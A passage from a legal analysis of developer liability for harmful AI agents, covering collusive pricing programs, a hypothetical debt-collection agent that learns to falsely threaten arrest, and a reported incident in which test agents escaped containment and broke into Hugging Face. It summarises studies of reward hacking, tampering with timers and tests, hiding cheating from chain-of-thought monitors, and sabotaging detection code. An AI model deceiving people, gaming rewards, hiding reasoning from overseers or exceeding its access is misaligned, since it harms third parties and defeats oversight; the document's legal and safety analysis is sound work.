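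The programs had also learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its price in response. Both then raised their prices to the old level over the next few rounds. No one had programmed or asked for this behaviour, but a price cut that brings retaliation earns less over time, so each program learned from its rewards to avoid cutting its price.

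Real markets change too quickly for a program to practise in them for hundreds of thousands of rounds, so it is fair to doubt that the simulation describes ordinary shops. This objection is weaker for language models, because they have already been trained before they start setting prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer told models such as GPT-4 to set prices for long-run profit, without mentioning collusion. The models also settled on high prices, and small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high the prices were.

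The main American law against price-fixing, section 1 of the Sherman Act, requires an agreement. In 2015, a man who sold posters on Amazon pleaded guilty to agreeing on prices with his rivals, an agreement they carried out with software. The simulation involved no agreement. Proving intent wouldn't help, since a seller may want high prices, reward its program for profit and welcome the result without breaking this law. Attributing intentions to the programs wouldn't help either, because courts don't find an agreement when rivals merely watch and respond to each other's prices, even when the rivals are human. That rule does limited harm as long as people find it hard to keep prices high without talking to each other, but the programs in these experiments kept prices high without communicating.

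## Recklessness: going ahead despite what training has shown

A prosecutor who can't show that a developer intended its agent to do harm may still be able to show that the developer knew of the danger and went ahead. Recklessness fits reward training better than intent does because training leaves a record of what the agent has started to do. But the record proves awareness only if someone read it, and a company can choose how much to read.

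### The elements and how to prove them

The Model Penal Code defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and each part of that definition needs its own proof.

To be reckless, a defendant must be aware of the risk. In the English case *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 lit newspapers behind a shop and left, expecting the fire to burn itself out. It did about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords quashed their convictions, ruling that the boys were reckless only if they had recognised the risk themselves, however obvious it would have been to an adult.

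The best evidence that a developer was aware of a risk is information that reached someone with the power to act on it. An email in which an engineer sends the head of the project a graph of the debt collector's threats climbing from 2% to 11%, and asks whether they should stop, is strong evidence. A log showing the same rise proves little if nobody opened it. Evaluation results fall in between, since companies usually commission them to make a decision, and there is often a record of who received them. A published safety report shows what the company officially knew, but such reports tend to describe risks in general terms, and a defence lawyer will say that a paragraph on "unexpected behaviour" doesn't show that anyone expected the threats.

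The risk must also be substantial, which depends partly on how bad the harm would be. A one-in-six chance is more than enough in Russian roulette, but it might not be if the worst outcome were a broken plate. In the debt collector's case, every debtor faces an 11% chance of a false threat of arrest. That is a substantial risk, so the difficulty about virtual certainty does not arise here.

With rarer behaviour, the risk depends heavily on the number of agents. Suppose each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying to break into an outside company, independently of the others. With ten agents, the chance that at least one will try is about 1%. With 1,200 agents, it is about 70%. An engineer who knows the rate and knows that there are 1,200 agents therefore knows about a substantial risk, even though any single agent is unlikely to try.

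Taking a substantial risk can be justified. A surgeon may operate knowing that the patient will probably die, if the patient would certainly die without the operation. The debt collector's developer has no comparable justification, because it could have deducted points for lies during training.

Finally, the defendant must have disregarded the risk, and taking some precautions doesn't always disprove this. In an English case from 1986, a martial arts enthusiast named Shimmen aimed a kick close to a shop window to show his friends how well he could control it, and broke the glass. He said he had allowed a margin of two inches instead of two millimetres. The court held that he was reckless because he had recognised the risk and only reduced it. Someone who honestly believes he has removed the risk altogether has a stronger defence against a charge of recklessness, although he may have been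 negligent.

### Knowledge and wilful blindness

Criminal law distinguishes knowing that something will happen from knowing that it might, so a developer that "knows" in the everyday sense that its agents cheat may not know in the legal sense that they will cheat again. The attorney Elimu Kajunju, interviewed in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), blurs this distinction. He argues that only the first company whose agents hacked an outsider could say it didn't know they could, and that after several such incidents, another one would be "at a minimum knowing". But a company whose agents have broken out four times in many thousands of runs is aware of a risk, which is the mental element of recklessness. Knowledge would require it to be practically certain that the next run will end the same way, and it isn't.

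Wilful blindness covers people who suspect the truth and make sure they never confirm it. In the leading American case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong company copied a rival's deep fryer, choosing one sold abroad because it carried no American patent markings. It then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court treated this as knowledge of the patent. To meet the Court's test, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

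The debt collector's release could involve any of these kinds of fault, depending on what the engineer in charge did:

| Before releasing the agent, the engineer ... | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| reads the logs and sees the 11% | Knowledge that some debtors will be threatened; recklessness towards each one |
| hears that threats are probably common, and has the transcripts deleted unread | Wilful blindness, which counts as knowledge |
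| hears that there may well be a problem with threats, and goes ahead without checking | Recklessness, if she realised that the risk was substantial |
| never thinks about threats | Negligence, if a reasonable engineer would have checked |

The second and third rows differ in whether the company acted to avoid finding out. Most companies that fail to look at their logs have spent the money on something else and never ordered the logs destroyed, so *Global-Tech* doesn't apply to them.

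One training practice comes closer to the second row. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes work at OpenAI in which a second model read an agent's chain of thought to catch it cheating on coding tasks. The second model caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% when it saw only the agent's actions. The researchers then penalised the agent for thoughts that revealed cheating. Under strong pressure of this kind, the agent kept cheating but stopped writing about it. A developer that has read this paper and still trains its agents this way can't rely much on transcripts that show no cheating. If it chose this training in order to get such transcripts, a court could well call it wilfully blind.

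### What developers knew about reward hacking

Baker and colleagues published their findings in March 2025, sixteen months before the Hugging Face intrusion, so OpenAI can't claim it didn't know about cheating in training. Other studies from the same year measured how common cheating was.

In June 2025, METR published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, by Von Arx, Chan and Barnes. On one set of AI research tasks, OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 39 of 128 runs, or about 30%. Asked to make a program faster, for example, it tampered with the timer. On a broader set of software tasks, it cheated in 8 of 1,087 runs, or less than 1%. Von Arx and colleagues think o3 cheated more on the first set mainly because it could see how the scorer worked there. When they asked o3 whether this sort of behaviour was what the user wanted, it answered no all ten times.

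In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for coding tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. A model could pass only by cheating, so the pass rate measures how often it cheated. On one version, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. This rate is a poor guide to cheating in ordinary work, where most tasks have honest solutions, but a better guide to cheating on tests like ExploitGym, many of whose tasks no OpenAI model had ever solved.

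Cheating on a coding test may be more closely linked to attacking a stranger than a developer might argue. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published evidence for this in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real Anthropic tasks that they knew could be cheated on. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training afterwards made it behave well in conversation, but some of the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent.

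The researchers had taught the model how to cheat and picked tasks on which cheating would work, so the 12% isn't an estimate for commercial models. The remedy they found may matter more to a court. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, it still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. A developer that read the paper would have known about both the risk and a simple way to reduce it.

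Cheating also spreads from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and rejecting the cheat did little to prevent this. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The 70% figure above is therefore misleading in one respect, because even if the chance that some agent starts an attack may be the same, many others may follow once one has started.

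Vaid published the study on 23 November 2026, four months after the intrusion, so it can't show what OpenAI knew in July, though it will count against later defendants. Even the 2025 studies prove only what people in the field could have read. A prosecutor would still need to show that the people who made the decision had understood the findings, which shouldn't be hard when their own company wrote the paper.

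### Was OpenAI reckless?

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, called both the test and the company's reported failure to act when it discovered the problem "reckless", in a letter quoted in IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Present hacking law doesn't punish reckless access, so a court would be more likely to consider recklessness in a civil claim, where it can lead to punitive damages.

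The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the reports on the intrusion would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". That describes the agents' conduct well, but recklessness depends on what the company's people did. A closer comparison might be a firm whose contractors have twice broken into its offices. The firm changes the locks they picked and, two days later, sends them back to the same job without a supervisor. Many jurors would say that the firm foresaw trouble.

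The defence would begin by asking what kind of trouble OpenAI's staff were aware of. They knew that models cheat, and by 5 July they had seen agents attack the company's own systems, but nobody outside the company had reported any damage. Does knowing about reward hacking in general amount to knowing that agents might break into another company?

The law doesn't require a defendant to foresee exactly how the harm will happen. In 1942, a fire at the Cocoanut Grove nightclub in Boston killed 492 people, many of whom couldn't get out because exits were locked or obstructed. The owner, Barnett Welansky, was in hospital that night and knew nothing of the lit match that witnesses blamed. The court upheld his manslaughter convictions, holding that reckless disregard for his customers' safety in the event of fire from any cause was enough. Massachusetts required less awareness of the risk than the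 Code does, but the Code doesn't require a defendant to foresee the details either.

Still, the defendant must have foreseen the right kind of harm. Someone who knows only that models tamper with tests has foreseen false test results, which are hard to describe as a risk of break-ins. General awareness of reward hacking therefore seems insufficient. The events of May and June are much stronger evidence, because they were cases of unauthorised access and some of the agents had reached the internet. An agent that breaks into computers and can get online is a danger to anyone with a computer online. Virtualization Review's *Just before Hugging Face breach AI kill switch bill was introduced* (2026) describes a bill that listed systems able to evade monitoring or resist shutdown as a concern. The general danger had therefore been raised in Congress before the breach, although the bill can't show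 what anyone at OpenAI was thinking.

OpenAI's best argument is probably that it didn't disregard the risk. Before restarting the tests on 7 July, it shut down the compromised service and fixed the weaknesses it had found. If the people who approved the restart believed that the agents could no longer get out, they were mistaken and perhaps careless, but not reckless. If they thought that the agents probably couldn't get out, they recognised some remaining risk, as Shimmen did when he aimed to miss the window by two inches. The messages they exchanged between 5 and 7 July would be the most important evidence in the case.

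Another problem for the prosecution is that the leaders handling the compromise didn't know about the agents' message board. Combining what different employees knew helps little more in proving recklessness than in proving purpose, because disregarding a risk means deciding to go ahead despite it. A claimant would do better to rely on what the people who approved the restart knew themselves, including the takeover of an internal service two days earlier.

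### Whether safety testing justifies the risk

The test had a serious purpose. A developer needs to know how well its model can hack before it can decide what safeguards to use, and a test that holds the model back may make it look safer than it is. If courts treated every dangerous test as unjustified, companies might release models without learning what they can do, which would be worse.

But a good reason to run a test doesn't by itself justify omitting a particular precaution. A laboratory may be right to study a deadly virus and still be reckless to do it with a broken airlock. The test couldn't have worked with filters that block hacking, but a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning and alerts a person doesn't prevent anything the test is meant to measure. It's difficult to see what OpenAI gained by leaving its existing monitors off, or by keeping possibly unsolvable tasks in a test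 for agents that had already tried to break out.

A jury would also have to find a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. OpenAI could point out that Anthropic's agents had also gained access to outside organisations, which suggests that OpenAI's precautions weren't unusual for the industry. That helps a little, but an industry's usual precautions can be inadequate, and OpenAI had its own warnings.

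On the public evidence, the case for recklessness is arguable for the restart on 7 July and weak for anything earlier. Johnson also quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, as saying that he wouldn't look to the main hacking statute for a charge as it stands. Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI knew of any access until a week later.

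### The advantage of not looking

Suppose two developers train identical debt-collection agents, and each agent threatens 11,000 people. One developer read its training logs and released the agent anyway, while the other never opened them. A rule that requires awareness treats the first as reckless and the second as careless at most, though the harm is the same. The first developer does seem more blameworthy, but the rule gives a company a reason not to read its logs if it expects them to show a problem that is expensive to fix.

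An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would make this advantage very large. It would protect developers of the largest models from liability for "critical harms" that they "did not intentionally or recklessly cause", as quoted by The New American, a conservative magazine critical of the bill. Such a developer would not be liable for critical harms caused by even extreme carelessness unless somebody there had noticed the danger.

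Wilful blindness is the usual answer to this objection, but it covers only people who already believe that the bad news is probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. A better answer is to require companies to investigate. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. In the United States, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies in October 2026 to report incidents and fix any harm, and warned that it wouldn't tolerate "delayed notification", according to Stanciuc. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, asked senators to go further. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hobbhahn wants outside researchers to have the same access as employees throughout development, and wants agents to keep logs of their reasoning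 that humans can read. A developer will find it much harder to stay ignorant once outside researchers have that access.

Legislators can also drop the requirement of awareness and ask what the developer should have known. Developers would then gain nothing by not reading the training logs. However, people who honestly failed to see a danger could be punished for it, which most lawyers find easier to accept when the penalty is money rather than prison. It seems reasonable to use "should have known" for damages and still require awareness for serious crimes, as long as companies also have a duty to monitor.

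Even so, good records can be used against the company that kept them. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, advises companies to document their risk controls, because jurors may see an agent's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and as a sign of poor safeguards. The advice is sensible, but a memo listing the risks a company considered also proves that it was aware of them. American courts generally refuse to treat repairs after an accident as proof of fault, so that fear of a lawsuit doesn't discourage repairs. Legislators could protect safety evaluations in the same way, but victims would then lose some of their best evidence.

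### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, announced a bill to make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and provide for both criminal and civil liability.

Accounts differ on what fault the plan requires. At a hearing the day before the announcement, Hawley spoke of products made "in a reckless kind of way". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) says the plan would make AI companies liable for designing agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly. A Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes a lower threshold for developers' liability: a developer is liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that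 its agent was capable of hacking. Stanciuc likewise describes a duty to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills.

The second version is a negligence standard. It would be much easier to prove than recklessness, because it requires the developer to have known only what the agent *could* do, not what it *might well* do. A locksmith, for example, can open his neighbours' doors, but that doesn't make him likely to burgle them. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its models could hack, because it was testing their hacking ability. Nearly every leading developer is in the same position, so the only remaining question would be whether the safeguards were reasonable.

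Under the test 葉 describes for operators, an operator is liable only if it knows that its agent will "recklessly" cause damage or loss. Read literally, this oddly makes the agent the reckless party and requires the operator to know about it in advance. A company that merely suspected its agent might attack someone would not be liable. If the test is instead whether the operator was reckless in deploying the agent, as Roll Call describes it, suspicion could be enough. OpenAI was both developer and operator in July, so the choice between these tests would matter less for it than for a business that had bought an agent from someone else.

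The bill would also let the US and state attorneys general bring cases, including for conspiracy and attempt. Those offences normally require purpose, so they would mostly apply to people who set out to use agents for hacking. Murphy has said that executives could face jail. If the standard for developers is "should have known", that could mean prison for negligence, which the bill's sponsors would have to justify.

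The bill wouldn't help the debt collector's victims, since lying to them isn't hacking. Prosecutors couldn't use it for the July intrusion either, because the US Constitution forbids punishing people under a criminal law passed after the act. LaCasse wrote on 2 October that the senators had announced plans to introduce the bill, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they had already introduced it. The White House is unlikely to support it, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that existing liability law works better than new rules.

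### A British offence of reckless or negligent release

Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, a person who knowingly does something unauthorised to a computer can be guilty if he is reckless about the damage. That doesn't cover an agent's break-in that nobody at the company knew about, and the Act's basic offence requires an intention to gain access. This gap led Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, to raise the idea of an offence of reckless or negligent release, though the firm doesn't argue for one.

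The argument for such an offence is that it would punish taking the risk, whatever came of it. Under British law, a driver who takes a blind bend on the wrong side of the road is guilty of dangerous driving even if the road is empty. Similarly, the decision to restart the tests on 7 July was equally good or bad whether or not the agents later found a way into Hugging Face. Prosecutors would also not have to decide whose act the break-in was, because the company would have committed the crime as soon as it let the agent run.

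American law has a similar offence of reckless endangerment, but the Model Penal Code limits it to risks of death or serious injury, so it wouldn't cover data theft. A British version would need to define how much damage to computers is serious enough. The test "capable of causing harm" would be too broad on its own, since it describes every powerful model and much ordinary software. Researchers who publish a model's weights would want to know beforehand whether doing so is a crime, because they can't recall the model later.

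The word "release" is also too narrow. OpenAI never released the research model that made up most of the attackers. It was running the model in an environment it believed was isolated, so an offence limited to putting a product on the market would not cover the case that prompted the proposal. Mishcon de Reya's own discussion mentions design and containment as well as deployment, and a statute would have to cover all three.

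Parliament would also have to choose between negligence and recklessness. A negligence offence would cover a company that had never thought about the danger, but it would also criminalise people for honest mistakes. A recklessness offence would require proof that someone had seen the risk. Mishcon de Reya expects this to become easier to prove, because after the publicity given to Hugging Face, the next company will struggle to claim that it was unaware of the risk.

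## Negligence, and liability where care was not enough

An engineer who never opened the training logs may have been negligent, though not reckless, about the threats recorded in them, because negligence depends on what a careful engineer would have done. Someone who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused them harm, and that courts compensate that kind of harm. When the defendant is a developer that designs rewards, most of the argument is about breach, but duty and compensable harm may be harder to prove.

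### Duty, and the problem of lost money

According to Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), software developers typically have a duty to build reliable software and a duty to give users the instructions they need to rely on it. Both resemble what a seller owes its customers. The debtors aren't the developer's customers, so they need a duty that also protects other people. American law has one for physical harm, which requires anyone whose conduct risks injuring others to take reasonable care, even toward strangers.

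Courts are less willing to compensate purely financial loss than injury or property damage. If a careless captain rams a bridge, the bridge's owner can sue, but the shops that lose trade during the repairs generally can't, partly because there might be no limit to such claims. A debtor who falls ill from stress may therefore have a better negligence claim than one who hands over her rent money. The same problem will arise with agents that shop, bank and negotiate. ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) mentions that OpenAI's experimental agent Operator reportedly spent someone's money without authorisation.

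Hugging Face could argue that the agents damaged its property, since it had to rebuild machines, but American courts have disagreed about whether harm to data and software counts as property damage.

Other laws fill part of this gap. The federal Fair Debt Collection Practices Act forbids debt collectors from falsely threatening people with arrest. A collector that does so must pay even if it didn't mean to, unless it proves that the threat was a genuine mistake and that it had reasonable procedures to prevent such mistakes. The collection company would have to prove its own care, but the Act generally doesn't cover a developer that only supplies software. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, that would require developers as well as deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable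 harm.

### What a careful developer would do

If the developer did owe the debtors a duty, it could have started by testing its grader. An engineer could write 100 pairs of practice conversations that differ only in whether the collector falsely threatens arrest, and check that the grader always scores the honest version higher. The debt collector's grader would fail because it scores only the money collected, so both versions get the same score whenever the debtor pays the same amount. The engineer would learn within a day or two that nothing in the reward discourages lying.

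The obvious fix is to deduct points for false threats, but the deduction must be large enough. In the earlier training example, the four attempts recovered $0, $0, $100 and $300, and the $300 conversation contained the threat. At one point per dollar, deducting 200 points for the threat leaves that conversation with 100 points against an average of 50, so the algorithm still makes the threat more likely. Deducting 400 leaves it with −100 against an average of 0, so the threat becomes less likely. The deduction must exceed about 267 points to have this effect. The grader must also recognise threats however they are worded, or the agent may learn to write that "officers sometimes visit" instead.

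A developer can find a common bad habit by reading a small sample of training conversations. Twenty conversations will usually reveal a habit as common as the debt collector's 11%. At the 2% rate at the start of training, the developer would need to read about 114 conversations for a 90% chance of finding a threat, which one person could still do in a few days. For a habit that appears once in a thousand conversations, the same chance requires reading about 2,300, and the developer would probably want a model to read everything and pass suspicious cases to a person.

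Removing impossible tasks needn't take much work either. Developers that choose training tasks by how often a model solves them can easily list the ones it has never solved. Some of those will be hard but possible. A sensible precaution is to have someone read the model's first success on any task it had always failed, since that success is either a real advance or a cheat. In the debt collector example, an impossible task would be a practice debtor whose script gives him no money, so any payment the agent gets from him shows that something has gone wrong.

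The developer could also have limited the release. A trial on 1,000 debtors would have produced about 110 threats and $55,000 of harm, instead of $5.5 million. It could also have required a clerk to approve each message, but Herbosch warns that people are bad at supervising routine work continuously, and that they become less vigilant if they often have to override a system's warnings.

Gilbert and colleagues propose that designers also keep "reward reports" that record what a system optimises, what other measures they considered, and why they chose this one. The designers update the report as they learn how the system behaves, and outside auditors and courts can examine it. Gilbert and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning needs such a record because many of its risks come from how designers specify the task, so checking the finished system's behaviour comes too late. A report for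 the debt collector would have had to explain why its reward did not penalise lying, which would have been difficult to justify.

### The Hand formula

No developer can take every precaution, so courts need a way to decide which ones it should have taken. In January 1944, a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank with a cargo of flour. The man in charge of the barge had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. He reasoned that leaving out a precaution is negligent when

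B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose the debt collector's developer could have bought a check that costs $400,000 and removes 90% of false threats. With 100,000 debtors, a threat rate of 11% and an average loss of $500, it would avoid

100,000 × 0.11 × 0.9 × $500 = $4.95 million

of harm, more than twelve times its cost, so leaving it out is negligent. Changing one number at a time shows how much room the developer has:

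| What changes | Harm the check avoids | Is it negligent to omit the $400,000 check? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $4.95 million | Yes |
| Threats appear in 2% of conversations | $900,000 | Yes |
| Threats appear in 0.5% of conversations | $225,000 | No |
| There are 5,000 debtors | $247,500 | No |
| The average loss is $30 | $297,000 | No |
| The check removes only 5% of threats | $275,000 | No |

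The check would have been worth buying even if only 2% of debtors had received threats, the rate when training began. At 11%, it pays for itself once there are about 8,100 debtors. A collection company with 5,000 debtors wouldn't have to buy its own check, but a developer that sells the agent to twenty such companies should buy one, because it would protect all 100,000 debtors.

The burden may include more than the price of the check. Herbosch notes that an AI system can raise false alarms or miss real problems, and that how much each error matters depends on the setting. If the check wrongly blocks 5% of the 89,000 honest conversations, and each would have brought in $100, it costs another $445,000. The total of $845,000 is still far below $4.95 million. A burglar's lost loot isn't a cost of obeying the law, and money that only the threats would have brought in shouldn't count as a cost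 of the check either.

After the check, 1,100 threats remain, with $550,000 of harm. If another $400,000 check would remove 90% of them, it would prevent $495,000 of harm, and the developer should buy it too. A further check at the same price, removing 90% of the 110 threats left, would prevent only $49,500 of harm. The developer may reasonably stop before buying that one, and the 110 debtors still threatened have no negligence claim.

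For rare but expensive harms, such as a break-in by an agent, P is largely a guess, but the formula can still show how likely the harm must be before a precaution is worth taking. To take invented figures, a monitor that costs $50,000 to run and halves the chance of a $20 million break-in is worth running whenever that chance would otherwise exceed 0.5%. OpenAI already had suitable monitors, and its agents had taken over an internal service two days before it restarted the tests, so it would be hard to argue that the danger looked too remote to justify switching them on.

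The scattered knowledge inside OpenAI is also easier to deal with under negligence. The leaders handling the takeover didn't know about the agents' message board, but other staff did, and a careful company passes such warnings on.

Juries don't usually reason by Hand's formula, and they can react badly to companies that do. After hearing that Ford, to save money, had decided against cheap changes to the Pinto's fuel system, the jury in *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981) awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. Many people reject the formula's premise that a stranger's injury and a company's savings are interchangeable.

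### Judging the company or judging the agent

The calculation measures the developer's conduct. A court could instead compare the agent with a reasonable person doing the same job. Rane argues that researchers should train and test models to meet the reasonable person standard, and that erratic behaviour should not excuse a model and "its human handlers", just as it does not excuse a person.

The choice matters most to the last 110 debtors. A reasonable debt collector never threatens anyone with arrest over an unpaid credit card, so every threat falls below the standard, however much the developer spent on checks. If the developer must pay whenever its agent falls short, it is like an employer whose driver has been careless, and its own care is no defence. Such a rule is worded as negligence but works as strict liability for the developer. Ayres and Balkin's objective standards, by contrast,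 apply to the people who design and use the agent.

Comparing agents with people works less well when the two fail in different ways. Suppose an agent that reads medical scans misses two tumours in a hundred, while doctors miss five, but one of the two is so obvious that any doctor would have seen it. Releasing the agent was sensible judged by its overall record, but unreasonable judged by that scan. Rane thinks the type of mistake matters as well as the number, because people can understand and work around a mistake that a human might have made. That is a good reason to study strange mistakes. But a developer that has to pay for every strange mistake, and gets no credit for the ordinary ones its agent avoids, may keep a safer tool off the market.

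The comparison would make breach very easy to prove in the Hugging Face case. A human tester told to use one specified weakness who instead broke into another company would plainly have acted unreasonably. The dispute would then be about whether OpenAI is liable for its agents' unreasonable conduct.

### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Some scholars think negligence law is unsuited to AI because nobody can predict what a model will do. Herbosch replies that only the kind of harm must be foreseeable, and that today's systems do specific tasks with recognisable dangers, such as a wrong diagnosis or a car crash. He accepts that this could change as systems become more general.

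The July agents began with an exercise on practice programs and ended up in another company's production systems. If an agent can do almost anything a person can do at a computer, one could argue that any harm a person could cause there is foreseeable, but then foreseeability would hardly limit liability. Courts will probably prefer to ask what similar agents have already done, so incident reports would be important evidence. On that approach, unauthorised access was foreseeable to OpenAI from late May. The debt collector's developer could have foreseen lying without an incident report, because lying is the most obvious shortcut for an agent rewarded only for the money it collects.

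### Proving what care would have prevented

A debtor must also show that the missing precaution would probably have prevented the harm to her. If the check would have removed 90% of threats, each threatened debtor can show a 90% chance that it would have stopped hers. That is enough if the court accepts statistical proof.

But suppose the best available check removes only 40% of the threats. It would avoid 4,400 threats and $2.2 million of harm for $400,000, so omitting it is negligent. Yet each debtor can show only a 40% chance that the check would have helped her, which doesn't meet the "more likely than not" standard. All 11,000 debtors therefore lose, and the developer pays nothing even though it was clearly negligent.

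Courts have faced the same difficulty in medicine, when a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance of recovery from, say, 40% to zero. Some courts award compensation for the lost chance. Under that rule, each debtor here would receive 40% of $500, or $200, and the developer would pay $2.2 million, equal to the harm it should have avoided. Herbosch favours wider use of such rules, but courts have mostly confined them to medical cases.

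The model's opacity matters less for this kind of proof than it might seem, because an expert can compare how often the agent makes threats with and without the precaution, and doesn't have to explain why it threatened a particular person. But the developer controls the model and the logs needed for the comparison. Herbosch therefore suggests either shifting the burden of proof, as a European proposal, since dropped, would have done, or treating good logging as part of the duty of care. A developer without logs would then struggle to show that it had been careful.

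### The absence of settled custom

Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, thinks negligence law will demand too little of AI developers, because they are liable only for leaving out well-established precautions that would have prevented the injury. He compares them to a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. A court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. A court would ask whether the debt collector's developer had tested its grader, but probably not whether anyone should have used such an agent on 100,000 people in debt.

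Reward design has few well-established precautions. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that there are also few legal precedents on how careful AI companies must be. But the lack of an industry custom doesn't excuse a developer from taking care. In 1928, two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the coast of New Jersey. With working radios, the crews could have heard the forecast, but most tug owners didn't supply them. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

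Weil's description is therefore a little too pessimistic. A court can require a precaution that the defendant's competitors don't take, if the claimant proves that it was available and would have worked. This is easier to prove for a tool the defendant already owned, such as OpenAI's monitors, than for a safety method that nobody has invented yet.

### Defective products

The last 110 debtors received threats even though the developer had paid for every check that was worth its price. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties. Product liability is less strict than its reputation suggests, though it seems a natural alternative and Herbosch expects courts to treat AI agents as products.

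American law distinguishes defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, as a cracked bottle does, and the maker is liable however careful it was. To prove a design defect, the claimant usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and that the product wasn't reasonably safe without it. This test is close to the Hand formula. Some courts ask instead whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

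An obvious alternative design for the debt collector is the same agent with points deducted for lies. The developer may also have a saved copy from early in training that threatens only 2% of debtors, though it would have to be nearly as good at collecting debts to count as a reasonable alternative. Herbosch adds that the alternative may sometimes be to use no AI at all, which here would mean using human collectors.

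Herbosch also proposes treating inadequate training as a manufacturing defect, which would often make developers strictly liable. His proposal fits a developer that meant to reward "lawful firmness" but used a grader that scored threats as firmness, because the finished agent differs from the one the developer intended to build. It fits the original debt collector less well, since that agent learned from the reward its developer had chosen. More generally, a manufacturing defect usually makes one item differ from the others on the line, as a crack does in a bottle, whereas every copy of the agent has the same fault. If any unwanted habit counts as a departure from the intended design, few faults will still be classed as design defects.

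The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would take a similar step by statute. According to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill replaces "manufacturing" with "development or process used to produce", a phrase broad enough to include training.

Warnings can help the developer without helping the victim. If a developer warns debt collection companies that its agent sometimes lies, it may escape liability for failing to warn, even though the debtor never sees the warning. The warning also shifts risk to the buyer. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* questions whether users should bear all such risks, since some users are small businesses with little technical expertise.

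Product liability also excludes purely financial loss, so most of the debtors would recover nothing. It traditionally requires that someone sold or supplied the product, which would rule out claims over OpenAI's unreleased research model.

### The EU's revised directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and a claimant doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may expect or that the law requires. The factors a court considers include the product's ability to keep learning after its release.

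The directive eases the claimant's burden of proof through presumptions. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect if the company refuses. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. If the product is defective and the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm. In technically complex cases where proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

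These rules would help a European debtor who developed a recognised psychological illness after a threat. Her lawyers could ask for the training logs, and a developer that withheld them would start the case with a presumption against it. A developer can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, but this defence wouldn't help a developer that could have found the threats by reading 20 conversations. Member states may also remove the defence in some cases.

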